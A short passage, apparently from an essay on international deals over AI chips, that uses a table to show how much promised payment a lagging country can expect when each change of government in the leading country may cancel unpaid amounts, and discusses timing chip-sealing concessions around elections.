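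Of these protections, only early payment would fully survive a coup, and only if the lagging party keeps the money or goods out of the new rulers' reach. Suppose the leader owes a fixed total, spread evenly over several terms of office, and each new government may cancel whatever is still unpaid. The table shows how much of the total the lagging party can expect to receive.

| Payments spread over | 10 percent risk at each change | 25 percent risk at each change |
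|---|---|---|
| One term | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Two terms | 95 percent | 88 percent |
| Three terms | 90 percent | 77 percent |
| Six terms | 78 percent | 55 percent |

A leader cannot pay out gains it has not yet made, so some payments will fall to later governments. The lagging party can still choose when to make its own concessions. If it seals a set of chips shortly after an election in the leader's country, the same government has most of a term to deliver what it promised in return. Sealing them shortly before an election is riskier, because the next government may have campaigned against the deal.
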